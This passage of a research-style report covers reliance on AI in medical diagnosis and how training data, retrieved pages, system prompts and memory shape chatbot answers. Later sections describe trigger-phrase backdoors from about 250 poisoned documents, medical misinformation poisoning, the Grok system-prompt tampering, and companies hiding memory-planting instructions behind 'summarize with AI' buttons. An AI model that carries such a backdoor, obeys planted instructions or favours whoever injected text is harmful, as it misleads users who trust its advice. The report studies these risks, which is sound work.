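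Rahman and colleagues connect the direction of the shift with earlier findings that commercial models favour the values of Western, individualistic societies. This is plausible because three companies' models shifted people's views in the same direction. But people who talked to a model spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers, and had to type at least a few messages about it. Thinking longer about a stranger's career might bring ambition to mind on its own. A group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or wrote notes about it alone, would have tested this.

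Even a brief shift could matter if someone makes a decision, such as accepting the job, during the conversation or just after it. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens. Participants' advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers did not record whether that advice favoured the personal or the social option.

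## What happens when patients and doctors rely on AI for a diagnosis?

Researchers can usually check a diagnosis against a right answer, so they can compare the accuracy of people who consult an AI with that of the AI alone on the same cases. Both patients and doctors are often much less accurate with the AI's help than the AI is alone.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had the problem at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each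 scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
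| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies that nearly half of them did. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. People in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

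### Where the right answer was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of the answers the models gave alone. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as one came up in the conversations, so the larger drop occurred after the model had already mentioned one.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, even though participants had a written description of the case. Seven mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One withheld details on purpose to test the model's suggestions against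 them later.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss seems to occur because participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the assistant gave a single answer and most people accepted it. When a chatbot offers several possible diagnoses, the user still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

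The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because a model that lists several conditions has more chances to include a relevant one than a person who lists one or two. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

By asking questions, doctors close much of the gap between what a patient first says and what a diagnosis requires. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final one. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions skips the history.

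### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and LLMs have improved greatly since then. There seems to be no published trial from 2026 that repeats the comparison with newer models and members of the public, so we do not know whether the gap has narrowed. One large trial, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, could provide evidence on models from that year (Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*). Its participants first guess unaided and then use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine (Veeva, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*). The results do not appear to be public yet.

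The older models also did well alone, so better scores for models working alone would not settle the question. Simulated patients are also a poor substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did badly on different scenarios.

Tests without users can still reveal faults that would affect patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises the public on health questions, including how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an independent evaluation of the product on 60 cases written by clinicians. According to Digital Health Insights, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that physicians agreed were emergencies,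 sometimes after correctly describing the danger in its explanation. According to Pulse, it correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases. Patients who followed such advice would sometimes delay urgent care or see a doctor unnecessarily. Pulse also quotes OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems and found a milder version of the same fault. All three sometimes recommended too little urgency, although GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers.

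Newer models also seem to be better at gathering information, though far from perfect. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical details one at a time before giving their assessment. More recent models tended to score higher, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. This score is not comparable with the 95% in Bean and colleagues' study, because it covers treatment and the weighing of alternative diagnoses as well as the final diagnosis. All 32 models were weakest at weighing alternatives. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes the same weakness in 21 models that researchers gave the case details step by step, although every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

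*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and Li, 2026) reports the most encouraging result with real patients. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, which takes a history by asking questions. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Clinicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one. This suggests that a chatbot can get enough information from ordinary patients if it asks for it. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients went on to see a doctor, so it does not show whether they could have judged their own condition better with AMIE's help.

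### How a run of right answers builds authority

Clinicians deferred to machines long before LLMs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

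*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses the best-known experiment on this kind of automation bias, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

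A radiologist who compared the first ten suggestions with her own readings would have found the supposed AI reliable. In the Beta model of trust, with equal weights and a starting value of 0.5, ten successes in a row raise trust to 0.92. The wrong suggestions came only after these ten, so the experiment tested how people respond when a source with a perfect record errs.

Radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI's suggestion was right. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience barely affected accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it somewhat reduced errors when the suggestion was wrong.

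We cannot tell how much of these falls the wrong suggestions caused, because nobody read the same mammograms without them, and some of the mammograms may have been hard to rate. We also cannot tell how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because all the radiologists saw them. An AI that is right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time would be unusual in practice, but a hospital could see something similar if it started using a system on a different group of patients.

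### When doctors ignore an AI that is right

A year later, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, they randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual reference sources or those sources alone. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

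If the physicians had copied the model's answers, they would have gained about 16 points. Part of the gap may come from how they used the model, since the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians had to decide what to ask. Like Bean and colleagues' participants, they may have asked narrow questions. They may also have seen the right diagnosis and preferred their own. Later studies suggest that physicians gain more from LLMs after training in how to use them, or when the work is organised so that doctor and AI collaborate, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026).

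Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice call for different remedies. A warning to be more sceptical might have helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but it would probably have made the physicians in Goh and colleagues' study use GPT-4 even less. A useful remedy has to help doctors judge when the AI is right.

### A live assistant in the consultation

Cusacovich and colleagues measured both failures in the same experiment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, most of whom had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked without any aid. At least one of the researchers lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation.

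Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was also right more often with the assistant (57.0% against 47.8%), but this difference could be due to chance. The comparison favors the assistant, since doctors in an ordinary clinic could look things up.

In 51 of the assisted consultations, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). Doctors can make the same mistake on their own, so the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where doctors couldn't see it. Its main suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points is a sign of over-reliance, but it was not statistically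 significant (P = 0.09).

Seeing the assistant's wrong suggestions may also have made doctors less likely to reach the right diagnosis, based on a comparison of the reported counts that the researchers did not make. When the assistant's suggestion was right, doctors who could see it matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%), while doctors who couldn't see it matched it in 47 of 73 (64%). Subtracting these matches from all the right first diagnoses leaves 6 right out of 51 consultations (12%) in which doctors saw a wrong suggestion, and 14 out of 47 (30%) in which the wrong suggestion was hidden. The subtraction assumes that every match with a right suggestion was counted as a right diagnosis. The numbers are small, and the calculation ignores differences between doctors and cases.

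The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this result as exploratory. They defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors got wrong in the same experiment, so a case that doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard and then seem to benefit from the assistant.

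### Does training protect doctors from wrong advice?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

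Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Because only half of the second group's cases had errors in the recommendations, the errors probably lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points, twice the average difference.

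So the training did not fully protect the physicians from errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below its starting level.

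### Do explanations help doctors spot errors?

A doctor knows enough to check an AI's reasoning, so an explanation might help her more than it would help a patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

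The step-by-step version raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the advice.

Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges below cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

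| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but no more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. They did better than the single-diagnosis group because they followed right advice slightly more often and also received it more often, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its answers. In cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning showed no significant benefit.

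The poor result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist stops looking for a sixth. But the list version's mistakes also differed from those in the other versions and may have been more convincing.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after seeing its reasoning. The list of diagnoses helped physicians who were not blood specialists enough that they no longer differed significantly from the specialists. The specialists did not improve significantly, and adding the reasoning made no significant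 difference for either group.

When the list left out the right diagnosis (a "biased" response), the gains largely disappeared, and some physicians did worse than before. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. Yu and colleagues estimate that a biased response multiplied the odds of not improving by 46, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to nearly 6,000. The study's design also partly explains the result, since a physician who had missed a rare disease could hardly learn of it from a list that didn't contain it. Only the answers that got worse are evidence that the list misled physicians, which is a separate harm from failing to help them.

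### Better on average, worse at catching errors

A reliable AI can raise a doctor's average accuracy while making its own errors harder for her to catch. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 1,000 patients receive the right diagnosis. The AI is right about 900 of them.

| | Doctor alone | Doctor who consults the AI | Doctor who always adopts the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients about whom the AI is right | 630 | 810 | 900 |
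| 100 patients about whom the AI is wrong | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| All 1,000 patients | 670 | 825 | 900 |

Consulting the AI raises the doctor's accuracy from 67% to 82.5%. She correctly diagnoses 180 patients she would have misdiagnosed alone, and misdiagnoses 25 she would have diagnosed correctly. But of the 100 patients the AI misdiagnoses, she now gets only 15 right, whereas alone she would have got 40.

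She still ignores right advice in 90 cases and fails to correct wrong advice in 85, although she would have misdiagnosed 60 of those 85 patients anyway. If all errors were equally serious, she would do best to adopt every answer, as the track-record argument for deference implies. But then she could not catch any of the AI's mistakes. A hospital that relies on her to catch them is counting on the 40 cases she would get right alone, but she gets only 15 right after seeing the AI's answer.

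One possible remedy is for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This preserves their independent judgement and lets them re-examine the cases where the two diagnoses differ. It may also reduce the benefit of the AI's advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly improved it when they saw them afterwards. Yet the less experienced physicians in Yu and colleagues' study wrote down their own answers first and still benefited a great deal, perhaps because they had little confidence in those answers.

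In breast screening, researchers have measured the overall effect of AI on patients, including any harm from the AI's errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

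The trial found no sign that radiologists had become worse at noticing cancers that the AI missed. If they had, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm. The AI also reads only one type of image, so its success is weak evidence about how a general chatbot would perform.

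### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who uses AI for months might also become worse at working without it. One of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises measured this in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

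The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become busier, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research rather than as an established effect.

In two randomised trials he describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate while it was running, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If the loss of skill is real, patients might still gain overall while the AI is available, but lose when it fails or their doctor moves to a clinic without it. Spotting adenomas on a screen is a visual skill, so the study does not show whether doctors who discuss cases with an LLM become worse at reasoning through a diagnosis alone.

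## Who can shape what a model's answers are based on?

In most experiments on reliance, researchers decide what the AI will say. In ordinary use, many parties can influence a chatbot's answers by changing its effective input distribution, the mix of material those answers are based on. Some change the model through its training, and others change its context, which is everything it receives along with the question.

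The chance that a model gives a particular answer is an average over the contexts it may receive, each weighted by how often it occurs:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(context | question) × P(answer | question, context)

The sum runs over all possible contexts. The first factor is how often a context accompanies the question, and the second is how often the model gives the answer in that context. Training, including the feedback developers use, fixes the second factor until the next update. Everyone who writes system prompts, web pages, memories or messages affects how often each context accompanies the question.

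Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reads one web page before it answers. It repeats a claim 10% of the time after a balanced page and 70% of the time after a slanted one. If 10% of the pages it retrieves are slanted, the claim appears in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of answers. If slanted pages rise to 40% of retrievals, the claim appears in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 34%. The model has not changed, so a test without web access would not show the increase. The developer could bring the figure back to 16% by training the model to repeat the claim after only 25% of slanted pages.

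An average over all users can also hide a large change for a few of them. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a certain firm 5% of the time, but 60% of the time if its memory contains a note that the firm is trustworthy. If one user in 1,000 has that note, the overall rate rises only to 5.06%, and an auditor with a new account sees nothing unusual.

| Channel | Who can change it | Whom a change reaches | What users can see |
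|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, subject to the developer's filters | Everyone who uses the model | Almost nothing |
| Retrieved pages | Website owners and search providers | People who ask about that subject | The links, if the chatbot shows them |
| System prompt | The company that offers the chatbot | Everyone who uses that product | Whatever the company publishes |
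| Memory | The user, and anyone who gets text stored there | One user, in many conversations | The saved entries, if she looks |
| Conversation so far | The user, and whoever wrote the material she brings in | One user, in one conversation | The text, but not its effect |

Any of these changes can be manipulation, an accident or an ordinary editorial choice. A company that tells its chatbot not to endorse political candidates has made an editorial choice, as a newspaper might. If an employee secretly adds an instruction to favour one candidate, that is manipulation. If an old instruction is left in by mistake, that is an accident. Users usually can't tell from an answer which of these produced it.

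### False documents in the training data

A small number of documents in the training text can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

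The trigger-phrase result is weak evidence about ordinary falsehoods. Few users would type the phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicts what the attacker teaches about it. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, would be contradicted by all the accurate writing about vaccines. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

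A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues tested how medical falsehoods in training data affect models. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the American health system where members of the team work. Common benchmarks for medical models did not detect the damage, perhaps because they cover many subjects and the falsehoods affected only a few. The team's own checker, which compares answers with a database of medical relationships, caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

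In both studies, the researchers put the false documents directly into the training data. An outsider would first need web crawlers to collect the documents and the developer's filters to let them through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would happen to text planted in web page comments, using a simulation that didn't alter real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. Text extraction kept the planted comments in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training set.

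Getting text into a model's training data does not guarantee much influence over its answers. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, large commercial models may keep very little, but the researchers tested no model with more than 1.3 billion parameters.

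### Falsehoods that a direct question misses

Asking a model directly about a planted falsehood is a poor way for developers to predict how the falsehood will affect the model's other answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and the researchers applied a fixed rule to its answers to select the capital from eight cards. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time when tested directly. Yet the rule selected it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

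In one small model trained on fewer false statements, 18 choices switched the other way, from the true capital to the false one. In 12 of these, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that there had been arson arrests. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts instead, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The models sometimes repeated the claim without the number, so a test that looked only for "183" would have missed those answers.

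The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to reach in a full training set. The results also varied widely across the three training runs, in which 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers asserted the arrests. The experiment is better evidence that audits can miss a false story than of how often commercial models contain one.

### Governments, news outlets and filters

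Governments can shape training data just by controlling their own press, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training set matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They also gave Llama 2, an older open model, extra training on 6,400 state-coordinated documents. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the government than the original model's.

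Commercial models show a similar pattern. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters judged answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training data, since developers may also adjust models differently for each language. The Llama 2 experiment makes training data a plausible cause, but it used a concentrated dose of it.

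*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article about the study, reports the researchers' view that this influence may be inadvertent. A government that censors the press to control its citizens also changes what models learn. Now that governments know this, they have another reason to censor the press.

News outlets can change the mix of sources in web crawls by blocking crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined state media in these crawls, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under government control. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the steep rise after 2024 to publishers that blocked crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the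 number from controlled outlets changed much less. They applied 2025 classifications to every year, but with 2022 classifications the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025. Their share can be much larger in languages with little other web text, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

Developers can filter such material out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one model's developers did this to reduce Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian-language pages about these subjects mostly present the state's view. Filtering out these pages was an editorial choice, as keeping them would have been, and a critic could say it introduces its own slant. Because the developers disclosed their choice, outsiders can dispute it.

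### Pages written for chatbots to find

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false claim on the day someone publishes it, without any new training. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated narratives from "Pravda", a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, in a third of their answers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Meduza (2025) reports that NewsGuard argued the network's real audience was chatbots rather than human readers.

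Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, but just four answers used such a link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

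The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects with little reliable coverage, where a search finds whatever else exists. They argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites would have turned up for all kinds of questions.

That test seems too strict. If a search chose pages at random, 10 planted pages would make up about 1% of what the chatbot read if there were 1,000 reliable pages, but 83% if there were only 2. Flooding the web works best where there is little else to find, so a successful campaign could look like a data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their results are still good evidence that well-covered questions rarely led these chatbots to Pravda sites in spring 2025. Neither study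 shows how often ordinary users ask obscure questions.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of retrieved pages more directly by choosing which ones a model received. They asked four models from 2024 which country various disputed territories belonged to, using the languages of the countries that claimed them. Pages from a country's state media moved answers towards that country's claims, especially when the pages came from its English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreigners. When the models received pages from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy.

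### Instructions from the provider

A company can change the context of every conversation at once by editing the system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's performance. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

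By xAI's account, someone deliberately shaped Grok's answers without permission. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person, whom xAI did not name, got around the company's review process. People noticed the change on the same day because the answers were so out of place. It might have lasted much longer if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

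An accident also produced extremist answers two months later, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks after an update that was active for 16 hours. According to the television station KEYT, xAI blamed old code that instructed Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering. Some of its replies to extremist posts were extremist too.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Publishing them helps outsiders only if the published version is complete and current. The programmer Willison pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed in July did not appear in the published prompt history. Even a complete prompt would reveal only part of what shapes an answer. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald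 Trump as major sources of disinformation on X. Since xAI said the prompt had not changed, The Decoder suggests that the company may have used further training or other controls.

These incidents show how quickly a provider can change its chatbot's answers, but nobody seems to have measured how many of Grok's answers changed or how many readers believed them. The co-writing experiments, which used hidden instructions, are better evidence of how a subtle system prompt can affect users' views.

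### Planted memories

Outsiders can sometimes get a model to treat their text as instructions, which is called prompt injection. In August 2026, Grok generated a false accusation against Musk, then attributed it to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). But a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The effect of an injected instruction usually ends with the conversation, unless the assistant stores the instruction in memory.

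Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers identified 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memories of people's AI assistants (Microsoft, 2026). The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking the button could also make the assistant save a note that the company was a trusted source, without the user knowing. The companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, so this was closer to covert advertising than to ordinary hacking.

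Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many of the notes assistants stored or how much the notes changed later recommendations. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier behaviour no longer occurs. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories. But a user who clicked a button weeks ago has no particular reason to check them, and may take a recommendation influenced by the note for the assistant's own assessment.

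### Drift as a conversation grows

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compares the positions models stated before and after a task that filled their context with text. In the formula, this means comparing P(answer | question) with an empty context and with a full one. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed.

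| What the model did in between | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debated another model | 54.7 | 24.9 | not tested |
| Heard factual arguments from another model | 72.7 | 27.2 | not tested |
| Read long political texts | 13.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| Did its own web research | 1.7 | 10.6 | 10.8 |

The rows are not directly comparable. The debates and arguments were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests, while the reading and research were about political issues such as gun control and abortion. For the debates and arguments, the researchers chose examples on which models often disagree, and a model may change its position more easily on these than on typical questions.

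Some positions would probably have changed anyway, because models' answers are partly random. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated the same questions, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported a false claim in 17% of comparisons, while the other chatbots' answers differed in 3% to 4%. GPT-5's positions on the same political questions changed only 1.7% of the time after research, so chance cannot explain much of their change after reading.

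After the models read a text, their positions tended to move in its political direction. They moved further for conservative texts, possibly because the models started out leaning progressive. Geng and colleagues then prevented two of the models from seeing the sentences most relevant to each question. This did not consistently reduce the change, so a text's general framing may matter as well as its specific arguments. The models' actions, such as choices between options that implied different political positions, also changed, though not always by the same amount as their stated views.

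Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long manifesto and then asks what it thinks of gun control may therefore get a different answer than if she had asked about gun control first. Her own messages are also part of the context, and models tend to choose answers that match the views a user has stated. Geng and colleagues measured the drift immediately, so their results do not show how long it lasts within a conversation. Starting a new conversation clears the earlier text, but an assistant with a memory may carry some of it over.

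## How far do slanted AI answers move what people believe?

Feeding material to a chatbot changes people's beliefs only if the material changes the chatbot's answers and those answers change what users believe. Most studies test only one of these steps. Researchers who plant documents or choose the pages a model retrieves usually measure only its answers. Researchers who study persuasion usually tell the model which side to take, then measure users' beliefs. Evidence for one step is weak evidence for the other, because a false story could appear in many answers without anyone believing it, and a very persuasive answer could be too rare to affect many people.

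### Chatbots that argue for one side

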